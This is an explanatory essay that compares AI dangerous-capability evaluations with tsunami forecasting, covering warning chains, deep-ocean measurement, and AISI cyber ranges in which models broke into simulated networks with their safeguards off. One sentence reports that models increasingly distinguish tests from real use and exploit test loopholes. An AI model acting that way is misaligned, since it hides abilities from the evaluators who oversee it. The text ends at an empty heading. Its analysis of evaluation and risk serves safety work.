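# Detecting a Dangerous AI Capability and Forecasting How Far Its Harms Spread

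## What a warning has to predict: hazard, exposure and harm

A dangerous capability is an ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could cause serious harm if misused, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. AI companies and government institutes look for such abilities with capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do under set conditions, usually before its release. A positive result shows that the model can do the dangerous thing, but not who will use it, against whom, how soon or with what damage. Tsunami warning centres face a similar gap after a large undersea earthquake, and they have spent decades narrowing it.

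Within minutes of an undersea earthquake, seismologists can say where it began and give a first estimate of its depth and size, because seismic waves travel through the Earth far faster than a tsunami crosses the ocean. They do not yet know how much water the moving seabed has lifted, whether there is a dangerous wave, which harbours it would flood, or who will be in them.

The AI half of the pair comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with tighter security than an earlier test network and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about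 $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows that these models can find and follow a path through a fairly secure network. Nobody can work out from it how many criminals will get an equally capable model, when they will get it, or whose networks they will try to break into.

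The earthquake has already happened, but a company that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model can still decide not to release the model.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers break harm into three parts. The hazard is the dangerous process, such as a flood or a campaign of break-ins. Exposure means the people and assets in its path, and vulnerability means how easily the hazard damages them. A ten-metre wave on an empty coast drowns nobody. A common shorthand adds up, over all the places at risk:

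expected harm = (probability that the hazard reaches the place) × (what stands there) × (share of it that the hazard would destroy)

Because the terms are multiplied, the harm is zero if any term is zero, and a large error in any term carries over in full to the estimate of harm. If a forecaster knows the hazard to within a few per cent but the vulnerability only to within a factor of ten, the estimate of harm will be accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and measuring the hazard more precisely will not improve it.

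Before the flood in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021, the weather services issued a timely and correct forecast and warning, as Reichstein, Benson and colleagues note in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (2025). The impact still came as a surprise, and adequate preventive measures were missing. A few weeks earlier, similar weather over north-eastern Germany had done almost no damage, because the land there is less hilly and its sandier soils let rain soak away faster.

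That contrast is in the hazard itself, before exposure and vulnerability are considered. The same rain made a flood in one landscape and hardly any in the other, so forecasting the rain correctly was not enough to forecast the hazard. Even models that simulate moving water partly failed in the Ahr valley, because they left out the debris the flood carried and how it reshaped the ground. Estimating the harm to people also requires maps of who and what is in the flood's path. Such maps are often coarse, as Reichstein and colleagues point out, and modellers seldom allow for vulnerability that changes over time.

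The same terms fit cyberattacks fairly well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. AI had made the hazard faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the damage came through weaknesses that defenders could already have fixed. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to attack. After the Zero Energy test, it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Taking machines off the internet lowers exposure and patching lowers vulnerability, without any change to the AI models.

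Attackers look for weak systems, so the hazard tends to be greatest where vulnerability is highest. The shorthand leaves this out because it treats the three terms as independent. Multiplying the average attack rate by the average vulnerability would therefore probably underestimate the harm.

### The links of a warning chain

The United Nations defines an early warning system as including forecasting, monitoring, risk assessment, communication and preparedness, all for the purpose of timely action. Reichstein and colleagues describe weather warning as a chain that runs from observation, through forecasts of the weather, the hazard and the impact, to a warning and then a decision. The meteorologist Brian Golding calls the five transitions between these stages the "five bridges of death". How well the chain works depends largely on its weakest link, which can undo skill in all the others.

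A version of the chain that fits both tsunamis and AI looks like this:

| Link | Tsunami | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Source event | An earthquake moves the seabed | A model gains the capability |
| Spread | The wave crosses the ocean | The developer releases the model, rivals match it, users take it up |
| Observation on the way | Deep-water sensors measure the passing wave | Companies and agencies record misuse and incidents |
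| Impact estimate | Models compute flooding and damage on a given coast | Models connect the capability and its use with damage |
| Alarm | A warning centre alerts the coast | A developer or an agency issues a warning |
| Response | People leave low ground | Developers tighten safeguards, defenders repair their systems |

Every link uses up lead time, the time between detecting a danger and its arrival. Tropical cyclone Rai strengthened rapidly in the last hours before it struck the Philippines in late 2021, which left little time to start new preparations.

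For AI, lead time depends heavily on the second link. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) bases the urgency of a risk on the harms already occurring, the speed of spread and the window for intervention. It adds that spread can bring into the real world risks that researchers had seen only in controlled tests. The same test result then implies a greater risk to the public.

Good forecasts can also fail to prevent harm. Over 4,300 people died in Libya after the Mediterranean storm Daniel, although television weather reports had predicted its landfall at least four days ahead. Reichstein and colleagues count poor communication among the causes. They also report that weather services have begun to issue warnings that describe the expected impact as well as the weather, but early studies suggest that these make little difference because they still don't teach people what to do. Mehta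 (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sees the same weakness in AI, where discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. Borrowing from bank regulation, he proposes a government clearinghouse that would take in structured reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to groups of defenders in each field.

A response to a warning also changes the outcome that the forecaster was trying to predict. Reichstein and colleagues argue that a forecast of a hurricane's impact would be most useful if it covered the effects of an evacuation, including jammed roads and the risk of moving frail people. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI (the most advanced models) could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, and Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026)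 that by late September observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The number of attacks alone cannot show whether the patches held attacks down or the attackers were slow to start.

### Tests, thresholds and open weights

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model a task, a set of tools and a budget, and score what it achieves. Developers tie some of these scores to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

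OpenAI has two such thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Before Astra's release, the company wrote that it could not rule out Critical for that model. The definition of Critical is demanding, but it covers only what a model can do and how important and well defended its targets must be. It doesn't cover how many attackers will have the model or how many systems have weaker defenses than the definition requires.

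Who can get the model depends largely on how its developer releases it. Many leading models are closed, meaning that they run only on their developers' computers, so the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers cannot recall such a model once they have released it, users can strip out its safeguards more easily, and they can run it where nobody monitors them. A test with the safeguards off, like AISI's, is therefore a poor guide to what the public can do with the closed model today, but a better guide to what they could do if an open-weight model of equal ability appeared.

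### The evaluation gap and the harm beyond it

Even as a measure of ability, a test score has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. In their evidence, which runs to December 2025, tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because real tasks are messier. But models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

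Harm is even further removed from what a capability test measures. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and a capability score measures neither. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) build on that standard and judge that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A frontier model's capabilities vary with its instructions, tools and surrounding systems, and most organisations do not even list misuse scenarios systematically.

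The consequences are hard to state with much confidence because they spread through economies and institutions as well as machines, and researchers have neglected them compared with model testing. One way to study them is through uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers can also examine records of use and incidents, or apply the structured risk analysis that nuclear engineers have long relied on but AI developers seldom use.

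Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people unprotected. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a partial way around this. It argues that defining the response governments would need across a wide range of futures is tractable, while accurately assessing and comparing the risks is not. The UK's national risk assessment illustrates the trouble with ranking risks by likelihood, since it excludes emerging risks more than two years away. This is a good argument for building general capacity, but it helps less with deciding when to use it.

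### The tsunami comparison as a question

AI developers and governments already use the language of warning. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". A model that passes the threshold may reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. Google wrote in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed such a threshold for cyberattacks, as Tech Policy Press reported. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for "early risk warning" on AI in a speech that *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes as its starting point.

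The developers use "early warning" narrowly, to mean predicting a capability, which is the source event in the chain. Tsunami centres try to forecast the flood after an earthquake has happened, not the earthquake itself.

They have become fairly good at that, though not from the earthquake alone. The forecast improves once DART stations, seafloor pressure sensors that report through a buoy and a satellite, have measured the wave in deep water. Tsunami warning therefore suggests that harm downstream of a source event can be forecast, but that the source event alone is a poor basis for the forecast. This raises the question of whether anything in AI could serve the same purpose as the measurement at sea.

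There are reasons to doubt the comparison with tsunami forecasting. A tsunami follows known physics over a mapped seabed, while attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defenders adapt. A downloaded model also remains available for misuse, so the danger doesn't pass as it does with a wave. However, a capability usually takes weeks or months to spread, rather than hours, which leaves more time to observe it, and each recorded misuse serves as a rough measurement.

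For now, warnings come early in the chain from hazard to harm. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Attacks with cheaper models were already rising, but the new warning was based on what two models had done in a simulation. The closest equivalent in tsunami warning is the first bulletin after an earthquake, which a warning centre issues before any sensor has measured the wave.

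## How a tsunami forecast is made, from earthquake to flooded coast

At 6:08 pm on 29 November 2026, an earthquake struck under the sea near Buldir Island, in the western Aleutians of Alaska. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued *Public Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026), which put the magnitude at 7.5 and told people along the island chain to move inland or to higher ground. The centre expected a tsunami to reach Shemya at 6:46 and Adak at 7:11, but it gave no wave heights and had not yet received any observations of a wave. It downgraded the warning that night and then cancelled it, according to Inquisitr's *Alaska earthquake* (2026). The two sides of the fault had slid past each other horizontally, which usually lifts little water.

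Forecasters can predict to the minute when a tsunami would arrive before they know whether there is one, because its speed depends on the depth of the ocean, which is already mapped. Its height depends on how the seabed moved, which seismometers record only indirectly. To forecast flooding, forecasters therefore have to measure the wave in deep water, fit a model to the measurement, simulate the wave crossing the ocean, and compute how far the water will run up a particular coast.

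### The first magnitude

Seismic waves travel more than ten times as fast as a tsunami, so nearly every first warning relies on them. Bernard and Titov (2015), in *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, trace the method to Sendai, Japan. In 1941, forecasters there began comparing seismometer readings with a chart of shaking and distance based on four earlier tsunamis. The forecasters preferred false alarms to missed tsunamis, and if the shaking was strong enough for the earthquake's distance, they warned the public by radio and through the police within 20 minutes.

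By 2011 Japan had about 280 seismometers and could issue a warning in three minutes. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains how. The agency simulates tsunamis in advance for earthquakes of many sizes and locations, and stores the heights and arrival times. After a real earthquake, a computer calculates the location and magnitude, finds the closest stored case and reads off a height for each of 66 stretches of coast.

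That speed makes the estimate less accurate for the largest earthquakes. The agency's quick magnitude uses the strongest shaking with periods of up to about five seconds. Above about magnitude 8, a bigger earthquake produces much stronger slow waves but hardly any more of this fast shaking, so the quick magnitude barely rises and underestimates the most dangerous earthquakes. The moment magnitude avoids this problem by including waves with periods of many tens of seconds, but it needs ten minutes of recordings and takes about 15 minutes to produce.

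Errors in magnitude are larger than they look, because the scale is logarithmic:

energy ratio = 10^(1.5 × difference in magnitude)

An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.0.

### Why magnitude is a poor guide to flooding

Even an exact magnitude would leave the size of the tsunami largely uncertain. Bernard and Titov report that only about 0.1 per cent of an earthquake's energy goes into the tsunami. If one earthquake puts 0.2 per cent of its energy into the water and another of the same magnitude puts in 0.05 per cent, the first tsunami carries four times the energy of the second.

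Tsunami earthquakes cause the worst surprises because they shake the ground weakly but raise a large wave. In 1896, one sent water up to 38 metres above sea level on Japan's Sanriku coast and killed 22,000 people. The shaking was so slight that researchers argued for years over whether an earthquake was responsible, and some blamed a landslide or an underwater eruption. A tide gauge record settled the question because it showed waves with such long periods that only a large fault movement could explain them. In 1933, another giant tsunami hit the same coast, this time after violent shaking. Many residents ran for high ground, and about 3,000 people died. The rule they followed, to leave when the ground shakes hard, would not have worked in 1896.

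About 20 per cent of tsunamis have causes other than earthquakes, such as landslides, volcanic eruptions or weather, and in those cases a forecaster may have no useful magnitude to work from. *Towards Tsunami Early-Warning with Distributed Acoustic Sensing*, a paper on measuring tsunamis with seafloor cables, describes the weak correlation between earthquake energy and tsunami intensity as a continuing cause of inaccurate warnings.

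Bernard and Titov call a system earthquake-centric if it sets the alert from the earthquake's location and size, and tsunami-centric if it measures the wave and forecasts the flooding. In their account, the early centres employed seismologists and gradually became providers of earthquake information. Japan began to publish wave heights in 1999, but these were offshore heights, and residents could not tell how a three-metre wave at sea would affect their street.

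The United States began to change its approach in 1987, after a costly false alarm in Hawaii. Its researchers made their first experimental forecast from deep-ocean measurements in November 2003, after two DART stations recorded a tsunami from the Aleutians. They predicted a wave of only 0.3 metres in Hawaii, which helped the authorities avoid an unnecessary evacuation. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed over 235,000 people, led other countries to build similar systems. Both American warning centres began using the method routinely in 2013.

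Both authors worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) laboratory that developed the newer method, and they contrast the two methods a little more sharply than practice does. Every centre still starts with the earthquake, because it often has no other data for the first half hour or so. The Aleutian warning of November 2026 was earthquake-centric in their sense, even though it came from the US, where the newer method was developed.

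### How a DART station measures the wave

DART (Deep-ocean Assessment and Reporting of Tsunamis) uses a seafloor sensor to measure changes in the pressure of the water above it, according to NOAA. A passing tsunami raises the pressure slightly because it adds water, and therefore weight, above the sensor.

The instrument has to be very sensitive, because in 4,000 metres of water a wave one centimetre high raises the pressure on the seabed by only about one part in 400,000. Depth helps by filtering out wind waves, which are at most a few hundred metres long and whose effect dies away far above the bottom. In a tsunami, each wave takes roughly 5 to 45 minutes to pass, which at deep-ocean speeds means 60 to 530 kilometres from crest to crest. A wave that long moves the whole column of water, so it changes the pressure at the seabed.

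Tide gauges also record tsunamis, and for decades forecasters had little other data. But a gauge in a harbour measures the wave after the local seabed and the harbour walls have reshaped it. Bernard and Titov think such a reading has little quantitative value for predicting the wave's height anywhere else.

A reading at one point in the ocean has to become a forecast for thousands of others. NOAA's scientists do this with a library of simulations that they computed in advance. They divide the great undersea faults into patches and simulate the wave that a standard movement of each patch would send across the ocean. In deep water a tsunami is perhaps a metre high in several kilometres of water, and waves that small simply add together. The wave at any station is then close to a weighted sum:

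wave at the station = w₁ × (wave from patch 1) + w₂ × (wave from patch 2) + ...

The forecaster looks for the weights that best reproduce the height, timing and shape of the wave at the DART stations, then uses the same weights to estimate the wave everywhere else in the ocean. For the Kamchatka tsunami of July 2025, the final fit used nine patches, with weights from about 1 to 11.

Different patterns of movement on the fault can produce nearly the same readings, so fitting the readings does not fully determine what happened in the earthquake. Carvajal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pacific tsunami records suggest similar rupture locations of two great Kamchatka earthquakes*, tried 92 simple models of fault movement off Kamchatka and found that quite different ones could match the wave shapes across the Pacific. This ambiguity is a problem for seismologists who want to know how the fault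 slipped, but it matters less to a forecaster for a distant coast, who mainly needs to predict the wave correctly.

### Crossing the ocean and reaching the shore

Because a tsunami is so long compared with the depth of the sea, its speed follows a simple formula:

speed = √(g × depth)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a depth of 4,000 metres the speed is 198 metres per second, or about 710 kilometres an hour. At 10 metres it is about 36 kilometres an hour.

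The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami provides a rough check of the formula. Hawaii is about 4,800 kilometres from the earthquake's epicentre, and the wave took 5 hours 45 minutes to get there, averaging about 835 kilometres an hour. The formula gives that speed at a depth of about 5,500 metres, which is typical of the north-west Pacific.

The wave also grows as it slows down. The energy that crosses a given line each second is proportional to the square of the wave's height times its speed. If no energy leaks away or bounces back, that product stays the same all the way in. Speed falls with the square root of depth, so height has to rise as depth to the power of minus one quarter, a rule known as Green's law:

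height inshore = height offshore × (depth offshore ÷ depth inshore)^(1/4)

When the depth falls from 4,000 metres to 10 metres, a factor of 400, the wave's height grows by the fourth root of 400, or about 4.5 times. A wave half a metre high in the open ocean would be a little over two metres high near the beach.

The rule fails close to shore, and at the waterline it gives an infinite height. It assumes that the wave is low compared with the depth, but a wave of 0.9 metres in the deep ocean would already be 4 metres high in 10 metres of water. The crest then moves through 14 metres of water at about 12 metres per second, while the trough moves through 6 metres at less than 8. The back of the wave catches up with the front, which steepens and may break. The rule also assumes that the seabed slopes gently over the length of the wave and that the coast neither concentrates nor spreads the wave's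 energy, which is not true of bays and harbours. It does not predict how far the water will run over dry land.

Forecasters therefore simulate the last stretch in detail. NOAA's Method of Splitting Tsunamis, or MOST, computes how the wave starts, crosses the ocean and floods the land. Forecasters feed the wave from the ocean-wide simulation into the edge of a much finer model of a single harbour or town. NOAA builds these local models beforehand, so during a tsunami it only has to supply the incoming wave. The local models give arrival times, wave heights and a map of the land that will flood.

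They also predict currents, which can wreck a port without flooding it. Bernard and Titov describe ships that break their moorings and batter whatever they hit. In their comparison, modelled current speeds matched measured speeds with 70 per cent accuracy.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Japan's tsunami of March 2011 provided the clearest test of the deep-ocean measurement. Within 56 minutes of the earthquake, a single DART reading had given an estimate of the tsunami's total energy that was within 20 per cent of the final figure, which scientists calculated from all the stations. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Kinjiro Kajiura had concluded that estimates from tide gauges and seismic data were accurate at best to within a factor of two or three. Because energy is proportional to the square of height, a 20 per cent error in energy means an error of only about 10 per cent in height.

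Forecasters must still work out what flooding a tsunami of a given energy will cause. Bernard and Titov report that experimental forecasts of eight tsunamis for 12 American communities showed about 80 per cent agreement with tide gauges. They don't define agreement, but it most naturally means a typical error of around a fifth. Most of these tsunamis were small by the time they reached the United States, and the communities had detailed local models, so forecasts for a poorly mapped coast would probably be less accurate. Even so, an error of around a fifth is small compared with the uncertainty in a forecast based on the earthquake's magnitude alone.

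Forecasts of arrival time are even more accurate. PMEL, the NOAA laboratory that developed the forecast models, reported that the models predicted the 2011 wave's arrival to within 15 minutes in Hawaii, Alaska and on the West Coast. The forecasters also produced a flood map for Kahului, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, six hours before the water arrived, which Bernard and Titov describe as the first forecast of its kind.

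### Kamchatka, July 2025

The earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025 was the largest since 2011, and it called for every stage of tsunami forecasting. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu issued *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) less than ten minutes after the earthquake. The message gave a magnitude of 8.0 and named Russia and Japan as the coasts at risk within three hours, but it did not forecast wave heights. At about the same time, the centre put Hawaii under a tsunami watch, meaning that a wave may be coming and people should wait for news.

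The wave reached the nearest DART station after 26 minutes. It peaked there about nine minutes later at 0.85 metres, the second-largest reading any DART station has recorded. NOAA notes that the first estimate of the earthquake's size was too low by at least a factor of ten, which is common for very large earthquakes.

Slower seismic waves had meanwhile given a better magnitude. *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, by McCreery, the director of the Honolulu centre, reports that after 52 minutes the centre raised the magnitude to 8.7 and issued its first forecast of tsunami heights, including 1 to 3 metres for Hawaii. A forecast for the whole Pacific followed after 1 hour 43 minutes. The centre raised Hawaii's watch to a warning after 78 minutes, according to McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC*. By then a DART station had confirmed a major tsunami, and the centre had guidance for the islands from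 two forecast models.

The wave began to affect Hawaii 5 hours 45 minutes after the earthquake. The centre's forecast, issued 52 minutes after the earthquake, had put the first arrival, on Kauai, only seven minutes later than that. The highest gauge reading in Hawaii was 1.74 metres above the normal water level, at Kahului, which was within the forecast range. The same gauge recorded about 3.5 metres from trough to peak. Published heights for a single tsunami can differ by a factor of two depending on which of these measures is used.

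The official magnitude reached 8.8 while the wave was still crossing the ocean. The Honolulu centre adopted the new figure nearly seven hours after the earthquake but did not change its forecast.

The forecast was less accurate elsewhere. The highest readings below come from McCreery and the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*.

| Place | Forecast after 52 minutes | Forecast after 1 hour 43 minutes | Highest gauge reading |
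|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 1 to 3 m | 1 to 3 m | 1.74 m |
| Chile | None yet | 1 to 3 m | 1.12 m |
| American Samoa | None yet | 0.3 to 1 m | 0.95 m |
| Guam | 1 to 3 m | 0.3 to 1 m | 0.23 m |
| Ecuador | None yet | Over 3 m | 1.04 m (Galápagos) |

The comparison is rough because each range refers to the worst-affected parts of a coast, while the gauges are in a few harbours and may miss the highest water. The ranges are also wide, so a reading inside one is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. Even so, the forecasts for Guam and Ecuador look like real overestimates, Ecuador's by a factor of about three. McCreery's timeline shows that in both forecasts the description of the earthquake still came from seismic data.

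Within about an hour and a half of the earthquake, NOAA's researchers had fitted their own model to readings from three DART stations, and it agreed well with readings from stations farther away. As the readings came in, they could see that populated coasts would suffer less than people had feared from the earthquake alone. A satellite happened to pass over the wave, which allowed an independent check, and the NASA oceanographer Josh Willis judged NOAA's forecast to be "right on the money".

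The forecast also identified the right stretch of coast on the American mainland. The National Tsunami Warning Center's *By the numbers* records that, four hours after the earthquake, the centre raised the far north of California from an advisory to a warning. The first waves arrived there about four to five hours after that. Crescent City had the highest reading on the centre's list, 1.18 metres, and major damage to a dock. Humboldt Bay, about 110 kilometres to the south and under the same warning, recorded 0.39 metres, so a single forecast height for northern California would have been wrong for at least one of the two places. NOAA (2025) attributes Crescent City's trouble to an underwater ridge and canyon that funnel waves towards the town, and to a harbour that amplifies them.

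The tsunami killed nobody directly. Vasily Titov, who co-wrote the 2015 review and has modelled tsunamis since the 1990s, credits this partly to the forecast and partly to luck. Most of the energy passed south of Hawaii. Near the source, where water splashed as high as 18 or 19 metres, hardly anyone lived on the worst-hit shores.

### Japan, March 2011

Hawaii had hours to wait for a better forecast in 2025. The coast of north-eastern Japan had about half an hour in 2011.

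The earthquake struck at 2:46 in the afternoon. Three minutes later the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a warning that assumed a magnitude of 7.9. It forecast 6 metres of water in Miyagi Prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. The estimated magnitude looked plausible because research had led the agency to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. The true magnitude was 9.0. Going by these two figures, the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the agency first thought.

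The agency's procedure was to check the first figure against a moment magnitude after about 15 minutes, but it could not do so because the shaking had driven most of the country's broad-band seismometers beyond their range. At about 3:10 pm a GPS buoy some ten kilometres offshore recorded a sudden rise in sea level. The agency used this reading to raise its forecast four minutes later, to over 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 3:30 it raised the forecast again, to over 10 metres along a long stretch of the coast. It took some 50 minutes to arrive at a magnitude of 8.8, and by then it had already raised the forecast twice. Pressure gauges farther out had also recorded the wave, but the agency had no procedure for using them to update a warning.

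*Tsunami and Earthquake Warning Systems*, Ishiwatari's review for the World Bank, reports that 60 to 70 per cent of people in the affected areas did not receive the revised heights. Almost half received no tsunami information or evacuation order. The earthquake had cut power and communications, and many residents were already on the move. Some who heard the first forecast may have trusted their seawalls to hold back three metres of water. The agency had also announced an early reading of 0.2 metres, which it later concluded may have persuaded people that the danger was minor. At Ofunato, marks left by the water reached 16 metres. Around 20,000 people died or went missing in the disaster.

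Since 2013 the agency has checked quickly for signs that a magnitude estimate is too low. If it finds them, it assumes the largest earthquake the area could produce and describes the expected wave in words such as "huge" rather than in metres. It gives numbers about 15 minutes later, once it has better data. The agency reasoned that a second warning may not get through, so the first must not underestimate the wave. It also added 80 seismometers that can withstand violent shaking and three DART stations off the coast.

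Forecasts of the same tsunami therefore included one of the worst of the modern era and one of the best, and lead time made much of the difference. The DART estimate was excellent, but it arrived after 56 minutes, too late for towns that the sea had already reached.

### What the forecast depends on

The physics of tsunamis is known and does not change from one event to the next, and warnings and evacuations do not alter the wave. NOAA can therefore compute its library of waves years before an earthquake occurs. The equations in everyday use are simplified, however. *Tsunami from Massive Kamchatka Earthquake Captured by Satellite* (Seismological Society of America, 2025) describes an unexpectedly complex pattern of dispersing and scattering waves in satellite data from 2025. PreventionWeb reports that simulations could reproduce the pattern only by including dispersion, in which waves of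 different lengths travel at different speeds. The square-root formula leaves this out. So far, dispersion looks like a refinement, since the simpler models got the arrival times and main heights roughly right.

The formulas need accurate water depths, so a forecast also requires a map of the seabed. Coarse global maps are enough for the open ocean but not for a harbour. Carvajal and colleagues had tide gauge records from 52 stations around the Pacific but could model only 24 in detail, because they couldn't get fine-scale depth data for some regions.

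Their study also provides unusually direct evidence that a coast responds to similar waves in much the same way each time. Kamchatka had another earthquake of about the same size in 1952, and it broke almost the same part of the fault. The researchers recovered the paper records of that tsunami, corrected their clocks against the tides and compared them with the digital records from 2025. The wave shapes were very similar. At 45 of the 52 stations, the travel times differed by no more than 25 minutes, and mostly by less than 10.

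Forecasters also have many past events to learn from, and can check each new forecast against tide gauges within hours. For events unlike those in the past, the method can fail even with observations from along the route. When a volcano erupted in Tonga in January 2022, Japan's forecasters saw no significant rise at islands on the way and expected a rise of less than 0.2 metres. *Preliminary Observations and Impact in Japan of the Tsunami* reports that the sea began to rise two to three hours before the predicted time and reached 1.2 metres at Amami. The eruption had sent a pressure wave through the atmosphere, which pushed the sea along and travelled faster than a free-moving tsunami, whose speed depends on the depth of the water.

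## What a capability test detects and what it misses

A dangerous capability shows up only if someone builds a suitable test and runs it on the right model, whereas seismometers run all the time and register a large earthquake whether or not anyone expected it. The result's value as a first warning depends on how the testers built and scored the test and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance.

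### How AISI tests for cyberattack ability

The simplest cyber tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The model's score is the share of attempts that succeed. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year earlier, no model could complete any expert-level challenge.

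A puzzle tests one skill in isolation, while a real break-in chains dozens of steps across many machines. Puzzles also lack realism and defensive monitoring. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives these as reasons for building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services. In AISI's first ranges, experts planted a chain of weaknesses, and the model started at the point where an attacker has just gained access to the network.

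The best-known of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with the attacker controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. A model works alone with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. It usually runs each model ten times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and get stuck on the next.

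Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, on 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Some weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished on 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished on 6 of 10 and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to solve.

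Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If a model succeeds on 3 runs out of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The results on Cooling Tower suggest a real improvement, since the newer version solved it on 3 of 10 attempts and the first version never did.

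A low success rate may not reassure a defender either. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts are also cheap: The Decoder reports AISI's figures for a 100-million-token attempt, which range from about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 down to $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker, open-weight model. But this calculation overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. In a real network, a failure may alert the defenders and spoil the next attempt.

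### Zero Energy

By mid-2026 the leading models could nearly complete The Last Ones, so AISI needed a harder test. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The designers planted no route in, so the model had to find one they did not know about.

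The table gives the results on all three ranges. The last column, calculated from the number of runs, shows which true success rates are compatible with each result.

| Model | Range | Runs solved | Compatible success rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
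| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The two Astra models have the same success rate on finished runs, but they differ in time and cost. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

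The models also surprised the testers by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### What the ranges leave out

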